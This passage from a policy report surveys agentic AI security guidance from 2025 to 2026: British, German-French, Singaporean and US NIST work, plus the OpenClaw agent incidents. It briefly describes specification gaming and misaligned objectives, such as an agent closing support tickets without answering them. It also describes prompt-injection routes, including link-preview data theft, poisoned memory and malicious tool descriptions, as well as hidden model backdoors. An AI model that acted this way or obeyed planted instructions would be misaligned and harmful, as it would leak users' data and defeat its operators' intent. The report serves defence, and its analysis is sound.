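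Most of his practical advice concerns the software around the model. Ordinary code should enforce fixed limits on what the system can do, whatever the model writes. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, the email assistant described earlier would lose access to the cloud drive and the ability to send mail as soon as it opened a stranger's message. The model might still follow the planted instruction, but its requests would fail.

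David C also recommends measures that make attacks harder, such as marking outside text clearly as data. He is wary of filters that look for known phrases like "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He advises organisations to log what the model reads and writes and which tools it calls. An attacker will probably need several tries to succeed, so repeated failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack.

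His main worry is that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after about a decade of breaches. Companies are now building generative AI into most of their applications, and David C expects a similar wave of breaches if they ignore prompt injection. The comparison is discouraging because developers were slow to protect their websites from SQL injection even though a reliable fix existed.

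### Can system design confine an injected instruction?

Developers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which changed how programs and databases work together but didn't enable databases to recognise malicious text. It's reasonable to ask whether they could make a similar change for agents.

Suppose the email assistant's model must write its whole plan from the user's request before it sees any messages. The plan is to fetch today's messages, summarise each one separately and show the user the results. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, and a second model with no tools writes the summaries. An email that asks for the user's five largest files can ruin its own summary, but it can't add a step to the plan. David C refers readers to two 2025 papers on defences through design, one by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, and one by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues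 that describes architectures for different situations.

For actions such as sending files, this is a good answer to the claim that prompt injection can't be fixed. If an email can't cause a file to be sent, the theft fails however persuasive the email is, which is a much stronger guarantee than a low attack success rate.

The design helps much less when the attacker wants to influence the model's answer. The candidate with the doctored CV only needs a higher score, and the system is built to produce scores. Summarising each email separately stops one email from hiding another, but a sender can still make the summary of their own email misleading.

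Some tasks also require the agent to act on what it reads. If the user says "do what Anna asks in her email", the plan depends on the email. The designer can limit the agent to a short list of actions or make the user approve each one, but then the agent saves the user less work. Restrictions also have to keep applying when the text is stored or reused. If the assistant saves a summary in its memory and reads it the next day with full privileges, the attacker's sentence could still affect what it does.

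The British claim therefore seems right about language models but too pessimistic about systems whose narrow tasks a developer can plan in advance. David C would probably accept this, since he ranks design above every other technical defence. A general-purpose assistant is much harder to confine because its users want it to do almost anything.

### The German and French design principles

In August 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the French cyber security agency ANSSI published *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, subtitled "Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems", which sets out principles for building systems around a model that is not fully trusted. ANSSI's list of its AI publications, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, dates the paper to 11 August 2025, although the agency's page for the paper now shows a date in May 2026. Privacy Daily's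 *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) mistakenly names the French data protection authority, CNIL, as the co-author.

Zero trust is a security approach that trusts no user, device or program by default. Older company networks tended to trust anything already inside them, so an intruder who got past the outer defences could move around freely. Under zero trust, every request needs its own check. In an agent, this means the surrounding software should check the model's requests as strictly as requests from outside.

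The paper has six principles, according to Uniandes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, an entry in a Colombian university's database of AI policies. Their application to agents is fairly clear:

- Authentication and authorisation. The system checks who is making a request and what they may do. An agent that serves many employees should have only the rights of the employee it is currently working for, or a junior member of staff could use it to read the director's files.
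- Input and output restrictions. Software limits what goes into the model and what comes out. An agent's output includes its tool requests, so a rule against sending attachments to outside addresses belongs here.
- Sandboxing. The system runs in a closed-off environment. If a coding agent works on a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer), a malicious script should damage only that machine.
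- Monitoring, reporting and controlling. Operators watch what the system does and can step in.
- Threat intelligence. The organisation keeps up with new kinds of attack and adjusts its defences.
- Awareness. Staff learn about the risks.

Authorisation, output restrictions and sandboxing are the most useful defences against hijacking because they limit the damage even if nobody notices the attack. Monitoring works only if somebody reacts in time, and an agent can send five files in seconds.

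ANSSI also recommends human supervision of critical decisions and transparency about how the system reaches its decisions. Transparency is difficult with a language model because its explanation of why it sent an email, for example, is more generated text, which a planted instruction may also have influenced. A log of tool calls is better evidence, although it shows only what the agent did, not why.

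The principles are voluntary and don't prescribe particular technologies. This lets a wide range of organisations use them, but two companies that both claim to follow them could have very different levels of protection.

The BSI followed the paper in November 2025 with a guide to what it calls "evasion attacks" on language models. The guide mostly concerns what NIST calls prompt injection, while NIST uses "evasion" for a type of attack on predictive AI. *BSI*, a blog post by the IT company ayedo, lists some of the hiding places for malicious instructions that the guide covers, including text in an invisible colour, file metadata, logs and compressed archives. The guide's countermeasures include filters before and after the model, carefully structured prompts and organisational measures. According to Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*,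 these make attacks harder but do not guarantee immunity. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* quotes the BSI as writing that there is "no single bullet proof solution".

The German and British agencies reached the same conclusion within about a month of each other. They differ mainly in emphasis, since the BSI gives filters a prominent place and David C expects little from them. The difference hardly matters for a narrow chatbot with no tools, but the British emphasis seems better for an agent that can make payments, because an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get past a filter that misses one attack in a hundred.

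### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer or a rented server. It appeared in November 2025, according to *OpenClaw* (2026), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's cyber security response team. It was previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. It can read and write files, manage calendars, and take instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Users can extend it with "skills", plug-ins that others write and share on the ClawHub marketplace. In China, where it became extremely popular, people call it "the lobster".

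#### The flaws

OpenClaw's problems included ordinary software flaws, risky default settings and the general vulnerability of agents to prompt injection. The most serious software flaws let an attacker take control of the program. One let an attacker steal the token that gives access to the agent if the user simply clicked a malicious link. The developers fixed this and two other serious flaws on 29 January 2026, but many users didn't update. Techzine's *Meer dan 40.000 OpenClaw-agents kwetsbaar* reports that a scan by the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations reachable from the internet. An attacker could run code remotely on 12,812 of them. By default, OpenClaw accepted connections from any network, and SecurityScorecard argued that it should have accepted them only from the user's own machine.

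SecurityScorecard's first search had found only 24,034 installations. Techzine presents the difference as growth during the study, but SecurityScorecard had also switched to a different search method, which probably accounts for some of the increase. An exposed installation hasn't necessarily been hacked. Alibaba's cloud service hosted 45% of the installations, which helps explain why Chinese agencies issued so many warnings.

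*OpenClaw AI Agent Flaws Could Enable Prompt Injection and Data Exfiltration* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a prompt injection that researchers at the security company PromptArmor demonstrated in February. The attacker's hidden text gets the agent to include a link to the attacker's website in its reply to the user, with confidential data in the address. Chat apps such as Telegram and Discord automatically fetch a preview of any link, so the app sends the data to the attacker before the user clicks. This attack would get past some of the design defences discussed above, because the agent only has to reply to its own user. To stop it, the designer would also have to check the links in replies or switch off previews.

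#### The Chinese warnings

China's industry ministry issued its first warning on 5 February 2026, after finding that some OpenClaw installations with default or poor settings carried high security risks, according to Liberal.gr's *Κίνα*, a Greek news report. By 11 March the national cyber security response centre, CNCERT, had issued a broader notice. It covered hidden instructions in web pages, malicious plug-ins and publicly known flaws, according to *Chinese cybersecurity agency warns of risks in OpenClaw AI agent software* (Zhang, 2026). It also warned that, even without an attacker, the agent could misunderstand its user and delete important data.

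CNCERT told users to keep OpenClaw's management port off the internet, run the program in an isolated container, avoid storing passwords in plain text and get skills (plug-ins) only from trusted sources. It also recommended keeping the agent up to date but turning off automatic updates for skills. Updates to the agent close known security holes, while an update to a third-party skill can make it malicious without the user noticing.

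On 11 March, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts", a date that Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) confirms. The full text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), goes through four common uses of the agent:

| Use | Main risks | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Office work in a company | Malicious plug-ins, intrusions that spread through the internal network, no audit trail | Separate network segment, minimal permissions, full logs, no unapproved installations |
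| Software development and IT operations | Unauthorised commands, leaked passwords and network details | Virtual machine or sandbox, no administrator rights, a list of forbidden commands, human approval of important operations |
| Personal assistant | Deleted or stolen files, hijacking through prompt injection, unencrypted keys | Access to necessary folders only, encryption, second confirmation of dangerous commands |
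| Financial trading | Wrong trades after memory poisoning, stolen credentials, runaway orders | Network isolation, official components, human review, an emergency cut-off |

Memory poisoning means planting false information in an agent's memory. In a trading agent, one false note could affect every later trade.

Under the six pairs of rules that follow, users should install the latest official version, keep the agent off the internet, give it minimal permissions, inspect skills before installing them, guard against deceptive websites and keep security logs on. Some rules are easy to follow, such as rejecting any skill that asks for a password or tells the user to run a script. Others are less realistic, such as not opening unfamiliar links or reading untrusted documents, because people install an agent partly so that it can read the web for them. The list of forbidden commands has a similar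 weakness to the phrase filters that David C warns about, since an attacker can often achieve the same result with a different command. A short list of permitted commands would be safer.

A centre under the public security ministry also issued an alert on 13 March. It warned that remote access required no authentication and that agents might exceed their permissions or ignore their users' instructions, according to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026). On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry association published guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. They advised individuals to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device, a virtual machine or an isolated container, and to keep sensitive personal data out of it.

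The Hacker News cites a Bloomberg report that some Chinese authorities had moved to stop state-run companies and government agencies from running OpenClaw on office computers. TechRadar's *Chinese government cracks down on in-office OpenClaw use over potential security risks* reports that several local governments were subsidising or promoting its use at the same time.

#### Warnings in Europe and elsewhere

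The Dutch data protection authority warned about OpenClaw on 12 February, according to a government reply to parliament on the site 1848. It was responding to malware that researchers had found in plug-ins, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency, to the agent's vulnerability to hidden commands, and to flaws that allowed remote takeover. Security.NL's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens waarschuwt voor risico's van OpenClaw* reports that the authority told people and organisations not to use OpenClaw or similar assistants on systems with confidential data, such as customer files, accounts or identity documents. The authority also advised parents to check whether their children had installed OpenClaw at home, and said that running an agent on one's own computer doesn't make it safe and that users remain responsible for complying with data protection law. The state secretary for the digital economy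 later repeated the main advice when answering questions from a member of parliament, according to Security.NL's *Staatssecretaris waarschuwt voor risico's van autonome AI-assistenten*.

The Dutch advice is blunter than most of the Chinese advice, and ordinary users are more likely to follow it correctly. Setting up an isolated container takes some skill, but anyone can decide not to install a program on the computer that holds their tax records. However, following the Dutch advice makes the assistant much less useful.

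Belgium's cyber security centre focused on the software flaws and stressed how much access the agent needs, including to passwords and all system files. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner warned about the extensive permissions that OpenClaw and similar tools may request, according to *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks*, a notice from the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

In *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WASOC) warned of a flaw that let malicious websites take over a developer's agent without any action by the user. It told administrators to apply the vendor's fixes and said it had received no reports of attackers using the flaw on the state government's networks.

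## October 2025 to June 2026: Singapore's guidance on securing agentic AI

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) issued draft guidance on securing agentic AI on 22 October 2025 and the final text on 17 June 2026, a month after the six agencies' joint guidance. The Dutch data protection authority had told people to keep OpenClaw away from confidential data, but CSA wrote for organisations that want an agent to handle important data and have to decide how much access to give it. The most useful part is a method for finding the places in an agent's work where an attacker could do damage.

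### Status, readers and scope

The text is an addendum to two documents that CSA published in October 2024, the *Guidelines* and the *Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems*. The *Guidelines* set out security principles for the whole life of an AI system, and the *Companion Guide* lists practical measures for applying them. According to CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), the addendum covers the new risks that come from an agent's ability to plan, act independently and use tools and data. General advice, such as how to protect training data, is in the older documents.

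*Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper on the open problems of agent security that CSA wrote with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, calls conventional controls necessary but not sufficient for agents. This gave CSA a reason to add to its earlier advice instead of replacing it. An agent's server still needs security updates and its users still need strong passwords, but neither measure stops the agent from obeying a malicious instruction in an email.

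The addendum is for "system owners", the people in an organisation who are responsible for an AI system, whether they built or bought the agent. The measures are voluntary, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Singapore CSA's addendum on securing agentic AI systems* (2026).

CSA's addendum does not cover AI safety as such or the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks. If a criminal uses an agent to break into a bank, the addendum offers the bank little help, because the bank's own agents may have played no part. CSA intended it for cases such as a criminal hijacking the bank's agent. The line is less clear when an agent deletes a database because it misunderstood its task. Nobody attacked the agent, but the same access restriction that would limit a hijacker would have prevented the loss.

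### Describing the agent

The first step is to describe the agent's components, system design and capabilities. Components are parts such as the model, instructions, tools and memory. System design is how these parts fit together, for example whether one agent does all the work or several share it. Capabilities are the kinds of things the agent can do.

The capability list comes from the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework of GovTech, the agency that builds digital services for Singapore's government. It has three groups:

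| Group | Examples | What a hijacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Reasoning, planning, handing work to other agents | A harmful plan that other agents carry out |
| Interaction | Writing to people, making transactions, browsing the web, operating a computer screen | Messages or payments in the organisation's name |
| Operational | Running code, managing files and data, administering systems | Theft or destruction of data, control of a machine |

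The last column applies the list to the hijacking attacks in the earlier tests.

Capabilities are a better basis for a risk assessment than the names of tools. A coding agent may have only a command line, but with it the agent can run code, read and delete files, change system settings and connect to the internet. A list of capabilities would show this, while a security team that only counted tools would conclude that the agent is simple. Listing capabilities also lets an organisation reuse its work, because two products with quite different tools pose similar risks if both can send messages to outsiders.

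The drawback is that capabilities are broad. "Managing files" covers both an agent that can read one folder and one that can delete a company's entire archive. The team therefore also has to record the limits on each capability, including which files, whose money and how many messages it covers.

### Finding the dangerous paths

CSA's next step is to map the agent's workflow and look for points where an attacker could exploit a weakness. The important points are those where the agent handles untrusted data and can also take powerful actions. An agent that reads strangers' invoices and pays them is more dangerous than one that can only summarise strangers' emails, because the latter has few powerful actions. It is also more dangerous than one that pays invoices from a list the finance director typed in, because that agent handles little untrusted data.

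Software developers have long used a similar technique, taint analysis, to find flaws such as SQL injection. They mark data from outside as tainted, follow it through the program, and check whether it can reach a sensitive operation without passing a safeguard. Data is harder to trace through an agent because the model, rather than the program's code, chooses the next step. The team therefore has to assume, as the British advice does, that whoever wrote a document the agent has read may influence every later step.

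This assumption also makes the mapping manageable. An agent that has ten tools and takes five steps can call them in 100,000 different sequences, too many for any team to examine. But if it reads untrusted data from four sources (web pages, bug reports, outside software libraries and the output of other tools) and can take three sensitive actions (run commands, read passwords and publish code), there are only 12 combinations of source and action to check.

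The developer could reduce this count by splitting the agent in two. The first agent would read web pages and bug reports but couldn't take any of the sensitive actions, and the second could take all three but would read only libraries and tool output. If nothing passed between them, six of the 12 combinations would disappear. In practice the first agent has to pass something to the second to be useful, so the security of the design depends on what that message may contain.

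A workflow map is easiest to draw for an agent with a fixed job. A general assistant has no typical workflow, and a map of what its developers expect users to do will leave out what users ask for. The team does better to start from everything such an agent has permission to do.

### Rating the risk and choosing controls

A team will usually find more dangerous paths than it can deal with at once, so it has to rate them by risk, which combines the likelihood of an attack succeeding with the harm it would do. The hijacking tests can help estimate the likelihood, provided the team uses success rates for repeated attempts where an attacker can try more than once. They can't help much with estimating the harm, which depends on the organisation, since the same hijacked email agent may embarrass a sports club but ruin a law firm.

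More autonomy tends to increase both parts. A programmer who has to accept each line a coding assistant suggests has a chance to notice an attack, but an assistant that writes, tests and publishes code overnight can finish before anyone looks. CSA includes practical examples at different levels of autonomy because the second assistant needs stricter controls, which would make the first tiresome to use.

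CSA arranges its controls by the stages of a system's life. For an agent, the work at each stage might look like this:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Planning and design | Decide which capabilities the task needs and leave out the rest |
| Development | Check outside tools and test the agent with planted instructions |
| Deployment | Give the agent its own account, with narrow rights, in an isolated environment |
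| Operation and maintenance | Log tool calls, watch for unusual ones, and repeat the risk assessment when someone adds a tool |
| End of life | Cancel the agent's passwords and access keys, and delete its memory |

The last two stages are the easiest to neglect. Adding a tool to a working agent may take a few minutes, but if it is the agent's first tool for sending data out, every untrusted source the agent reads becomes a possible route for data theft. An abandoned agent may still have a valid key to the customer database years after the project ended.

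### The main controls

**Limiting agency** means reducing what an agent can do and how far it can go without a person. A developer can remove tools, replace a general command line with a few fixed commands, or cap the number of steps an agent may take and the money it may spend. This extends least privilege to how much an agent uses its rights, because an agent with suitable rights can still do harm by using them 10,000 times.

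**Authorisation** decides whether a particular request is allowed. As in the German and French principles, an agent should have only the rights of the person it works for, and the database or other software around the model has to enforce them.

**Segmentation** divides a system so that a break-in in one part doesn't spread. It can apply to networks, data, memory and the agents themselves. For example, one agent may read outside documents while another, which never sees their text, can change records. This makes the system somewhat less flexible, because the second agent can't use details the first had no way to report.

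**Secure communication between agents** requires both protecting messages in transit and restricting what the receiving agent will accept. Encryption and authentication show which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but a hijacked agent can still send authentic messages containing malicious instructions. A message with fixed fields, such as a date and a yes-or-no answer, gives an attacker much less room than a paragraph of text.

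**Human approval** means a person must approve an action before the agent can take it. It works best for rare actions with serious consequences, when the reviewer can see the exact action and not only the agent's description of it. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day, the reviewer will probably start to approve everything. Requiring approval only for actions the organisation can't undo, such as outgoing payments, keeps the number of requests low.

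### An example: opening accounts for new clients

CSA's examples for the addendum include app development and coding assistants, automated client onboarding and automated fraud detection. Client onboarding, in which a business such as a bank checks new customers and opens their accounts, is a good example of the method because the applicant supplies most of the data and may be a criminal. The bank below is hypothetical, and its workflow and ratings only illustrate how a team could apply the method.

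The bank's agent works as follows:

1. It reads the applicant's form and uploaded documents, such as a passport and proof of address.
2. It searches the bank's customer database to see whether the applicant already has an account.
3. It looks up the applicant's employer or company on the web.
4. It gives the application a risk score and writes a summary.
5. It opens the account, emails the applicant for more documents, or passes the case to a member of staff.

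The untrusted data enters in steps 1 and 3, since an applicant can put hidden text in a document or on a company website. The powerful actions are in steps 2, 4 and 5. The team then rates the paths between them:

| Path | Possible harm | Likelihood | Impact | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document to database to email | The agent sends the applicant other customers' data | Medium | High | Limit each search to the applicant's own details, and build emails from fixed templates |
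| Document to risk score to account | A money launderer gets an account | High | High | Calculate the score with fixed rules, and have staff approve risky cases |
| Document to memory to later cases | One applicant influences decisions about others | Low | High | Start every application with an empty memory |
| Website to summary to reviewer | A misleading summary persuades the reviewer | High | Medium | Show the reviewer the original documents and the source of each statement |

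The first path resembles the email theft in the American tests. The British rule would block this path because it says a model's privileges should drop to the level of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An applicant has no right to see other customers' records, so once the agent opened the application, the database would reject a search for them.

The second path is harder to close because the applicant wants the system to do its normal job but reach the wrong result. Fixed rules help only if the facts they use are reliable. If the model reads "annual income: $90,000" in a forged payslip, even a correct rule will produce the wrong score. The bank would have to confirm important facts with a source the applicant doesn't control, such as a government identity service, just as it would without an agent.

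The bank also has to decide which cases its staff will review. If it receives 200 applications a day and a proper review takes three minutes, reviewing them all takes ten hours a day. Letting the agent choose the suspicious ones would save time, but the attacker's document may tell the agent that the case is routine. The choice should therefore depend on fixed criteria, such as the country of residence or a failed identity check.

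Reviewing a random sample also helps because no document can influence which applications are selected. If staff review 5% of the remaining applications at random, a single manipulated application has a 95% chance of avoiding review. If a gang submits 40, the chance that staff see none of them is only about 13% (0.95^40 ≈ 0.13). As long as reviewers can recognise a manipulated application, random review therefore protects quite well against large-scale attacks, but only weakly against a fraudster who submits only one.

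After choosing controls, the team has to rate the paths again and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The bank might let the agent open basic accounts by itself but require staff to open accounts that permit large foreign transfers.

### Protocols for tools and for other agents

The addendum's annexes cover two protocols that many agents use, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets agents connect to outside tools and data. A2A, which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different makers pass tasks to each other. Both make new connections easy, and each new connection adds a source of text or a possible action to the workflow map.

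A program that offers tools through MCP is called a server. It sends the agent a name and a description for each tool, and the scaffolding usually adds these to the model's input. A malicious server can therefore hide instructions in a description and attack the agent before it uses any of the server's tools. A server that was harmless when a company approved it can also change its descriptions later. A company can reduce both risks by keeping a list of approved servers, using only the version it has checked and reviewing any changes.

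An MCP server can also become a confused deputy. Suppose a server uses the same powerful key to a company's document store for every agent that connects. An agent working for an intern can then get documents that the intern could not open directly. To prevent this, the server has to check whose request it is handling and apply that person's access rights.

Under A2A, an agent publishes a "card" that describes what it does, where other agents can reach it and how they should identify themselves. Two agents can work together without sharing their memory or showing each other their tools. This protects trade secrets, but it also means a company can't see how its partner's agent reached an answer or what hostile text that agent may have read. On the workflow map, the company should treat the answer as untrusted data, even if it trusts the partner.

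### From draft to final text

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, announced the draft at the country's annual cyber security conference (CSA, 2025). The consultation ran until 31 December. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore sent its comments, *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (AmChamSG, 2025), to CSA's chief executive on 30 December. The security company CrowdStrike replied the next day.

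CrowdStrike's *Request for Comment Response* (2025) strongly supported CSA's decision to address the risks of agents through an addendum organised by risk and life-cycle stage, and welcomed the focus on capabilities. This support carries some weight because CrowdStrike deals with intrusions professionally, but the company also sells security products and benefits from guidance that encourages organisations to assess and monitor their agents.

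The final text keeps the features that CrowdStrike praised, so the consultation did not change the basic approach. CSA describes the text as a way to identify risks from an agent's capabilities and choose controls across the life cycle, and the measures are voluntary. On its publication page, CSA thanks its partners in industry, government and other countries but does not explain which comments led to changes, so readers have to compare the two versions to see how far companies influenced the text.

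The addendum's June 2026 text is final, but the page's opening line still describes it as released "for public consultation". The page is dated 17 June 2026 and gives the consultation's closing date further down.

### The governance framework for agentic AI

Another Singaporean agency published broader advice between the draft and the final addendum. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecommunications and media and promotes the digital economy, launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework, which is also voluntary, advises organisations to assess and limit risks before they use an agent, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users use agents responsibly.

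Both documents cover limits on an agent's access and human approval, but they apply differently when an agent fails. Suppose the bank's agent wrongly rejects an honest applicant. Under the governance framework, the bank has to consider who is responsible for the decision and whether its staff could have stepped in. The addendum becomes relevant if someone caused the rejection by tampering with the agent or its data. The bank may not know at first whether anyone did, so it needs the same log of what the agent read and did in either case.

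## January to May 2026: the US request for information, the replies and the standards work

Unlike Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which asked for comments on a draft, CAISI, the American centre, started with questions. On 8 January 2026 it published a request for information about AI agent security in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of official notices, and it accepted replies until 9 March. Other NIST staff were working on two narrower projects, one on how an organisation should identify its agents and the other on adapting NIST's existing catalogue of security controls to them. Neither project had produced finished guidance by December 2026.

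### Which agents the request covered

In NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), CAISI defined an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The word "discretionary" excludes much ordinary automation. For example, a program that sends every customer an invoice each month isn't an agent, even if a language model writes the covering note, because the model can't decide to send anything.

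CAISI then narrowed the subject to agents that can affect "external state", meaning they can make lasting changes outside the agent system itself. A chatbot that only looks up answers in a company's manuals was outside the request, but the same chatbot would be covered if the company let it issue refunds. Agents that only read are harder to place. A research assistant that browses the web and writes a report is not supposed to change anything, but in PromptArmor's demonstration with OpenClaw, a link in a reply was enough to send confidential data to an attacker.

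CAISI excluded general views on generative AI and accounts of criminals using agents for cyberattacks, a type of misuse covered by a separate NIST draft, AI 800-1. CAISI also excluded weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks. This last exclusion kept the replies focused but left out much of what was going wrong at the time. An organisation that guarded only against risks specific to agents would still have been exposed to the software flaws that OpenClaw's developers fixed three weeks into the comment period.

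Some respondents thought it was too early for any definition of "AI agent". Anthropic wrote in its reply that the term has no rigorous, settled definition yet, and that this is in some ways a healthy sign because developers are still trying out very different designs.

### Three kinds of risk

CAISI asked about risks that come from having a machine learning model inside the system, and divided them into three categories.

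**Adversarial data** is data that an attacker supplies for the model to process. The main examples are data poisoning during training and indirect prompt injection while the model is running. CAISI's hijacking experiments fall into this category.

A deliberate backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a model. Testing is a weak defence because the tester would have to guess the input that triggers it. Suppose a coding agent inserts a security hole only when it sees one particular six-digit project number. A tester who tries 1,000 random numbers has a 0.1% chance of triggering it.

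**Uncompromised models that still do harm.** The model's behaviour threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability even though nobody has tampered with the model or its data. CAISI's examples are specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of a goal but not its intent, and the pursuit of misaligned objectives, which are aims its developers did not want. An agent told to reduce the number of open support tickets to zero might close them all without answering any. If customers lose their records as a result, this is a security problem under CAISI's definition, even without an attacker.

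The categories need different defences. A filter that looks for malicious instructions may stop some adversarial data, but it will find nothing suspicious in the support tickets, and a backdoor's trigger can be an innocent phrase. Restricting access is one of the few measures that help in all three cases, because an agent without permission to delete records can't be made to delete them by an attacker, a backdoor or a badly worded goal.

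NIST draws the boundary between the first two categories differently in the accompanying press release, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, which lists poisoned models under "insecure models" instead of adversarial data. Both arrangements make sense, since data poisoning is a method and a backdoor is one of its possible results. But anyone counting incidents by category will get different totals depending on which NIST text they follow.

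CAISI's more important decision was to include uncompromised models. Security teams usually ask what an adversary can do, while reliability engineers deal with accidents. CAISI treated both as security problems because the damage is the same. The definition of a control incident that NIST, NSA and CISA adopted in October 2026 covers many of the same cases.

### The questions

The request contains 24 lettered questions in five groups. For respondents with little time, CAISI marked nine as priorities.

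| Group | What CAISI wanted to know | Priority questions |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | What is unique to agents, how threats vary with tools and deployment, how they are changing, what multi-agent systems add | 2 of 5 |
| Security practices | Which controls work on the model, the surrounding system and human oversight, how mature they are, and which existing guidelines apply | 2 of 5 |
| Assessment | How to find weaknesses in development, detect incidents later and judge one particular agent | 2 of 4 |
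| Deployment environments | How to restrict, monitor and reverse what an agent does, and how it should deal with people, machines and other agents | 3 of 5 |
| Additional considerations | Where government help and research matter most, and what other countries and fields have to teach | None |

One of the more useful priority questions is about undoing an agent's unwanted actions. Whether an action can be undone often depends on the software around the agent. Nobody can recall an email once it has reached a stranger, but a mail system that holds an agent's messages for ten minutes gives its owner a chance to cancel them. A deleted file can be recovered from a backup that the agent can't reach. An organisation with such delays and backups needs fewer human approvals.

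CAISI also asked how mature each defence is in research and in practice. The two can differ greatly. For instance, researchers published papers in 2025 on a design in which a model writes its plan before reading any outside text, but a company that buys an agent can't use this design unless the supplier has built it in.

### The official summary of the replies

NIST received more than 80 substantive comments, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an overview of the filings by the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. CAISI published its own account in May 2026 as NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that security concerns hold back their adoption, and that basic cyber security principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the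 government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

This consensus is less informative than it sounds. CAISI had asked specifically about threats unique to agents and had said in the request that security problems could hinder adoption, so people who thought agents posed no new threat had little reason to reply. "Relevant but in need of adaptation" also covers both people who want a few extra paragraphs in an existing standard and people who want to rethink the subject. The individual submissions show more disagreement.

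### Where the submissions differ

#### Extending the old frameworks

The most common view was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a separate one for agents. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) attributes this view to almost everyone, including Amazon, Microsoft, the telecoms association USTelecom and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They want NIST to add material on agents to documents such as the Cybersecurity Framework, which organises a company's security work, and SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. The software trade groups TechNet and BSA also replied. According to Cybersecurity Dive, industry recommendations included mapping any new guidance to existing NIST publications and publishing reference implementations, which are working examples that others can copy.

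The practical case for building on existing frameworks is strong. A company that already follows SP 800-53 has staff who know it, software that records compliance and auditors who check it. A second framework would duplicate much of that work, and the two might conflict. Large suppliers also have a commercial interest in this approach, since they have already paid to comply with the existing frameworks and newcomers have not.

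Academic computer scientists replied through a joint submission from the Computing Community Consortium and the Computing Research Association. Mackoul (2026) introduces it in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, writing that securing agents is in many ways "fundamentally different" from past cyber security challenges.

The two sides are closer than they sound, because a security framework contains both aims and techniques. Aims such as least privilege and keeping logs carry over easily to agents. Techniques often rely on the assumption that a program with valid permissions does what its owner built it to do, which doesn't hold for agents. For example, the email assistant can pass a login check and still steal files. NIST can therefore keep its frameworks, as industry wants, but it can't assume that every control in them still works.

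#### Regulation, human control and adoption

CCIA (2026), an association of computer and communications companies, warned that overly prescriptive or blanket regulation could hold back useful agents "without meaningfully improving privacy and security outcomes". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, drew on its research into real incidents involving agents and legal and institutional ways to keep them under human control. It argued that the public and businesses would adopt agents more readily once these problems had been dealt with.

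Both organisations appeal to adoption, which CAISI had given as a reason for the whole exercise, but they disagree about what is slowing it down. CCIA is right if companies hesitate because the rules are burdensome or unclear, but stricter requirements could speed adoption up if companies hesitate because they don't trust the agents. A survey of organisations that had considered an agent and decided against it would be better evidence than either side's assertions, but such organisations are unlikely to answer a technical request from NIST.

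#### Shared passwords

In response to the question about unique threats, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used standards for logging in, wrote that the most pressing one is "not a novel technical exploit but a widespread practice" in which people give agents their own passwords and access keys. It based this on its continuing threat analysis and on what members had seen in regulated sectors such as finance, healthcare and government contracting.

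Prompt injection and password sharing make each other worse. If an employee gives an agent her password so that it can file her expenses, and her account also opens the customer database, anyone who hijacks the agent can get at the customer data too. The database records her as the person who took it. The company can't cut off the agent without also locking her out, at least until she has a new password.

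The OpenID Foundation develops standards that would replace password sharing, so naming it as the most pressing threat suits the foundation's own work. But NIST received the same complaint in comments on its identity project, and any company can easily check for the practice.

### What the replies can't measure

A consultation is a good way to learn what interested parties believe, what they want and which practices they have come across, but it doesn't reliably measure how often anything happens. If 60 of 80 respondents had named prompt injection as the main threat, that wouldn't mean prompt injection caused three-quarters of the incidents, because several respondents might have had the same published experiments in mind.

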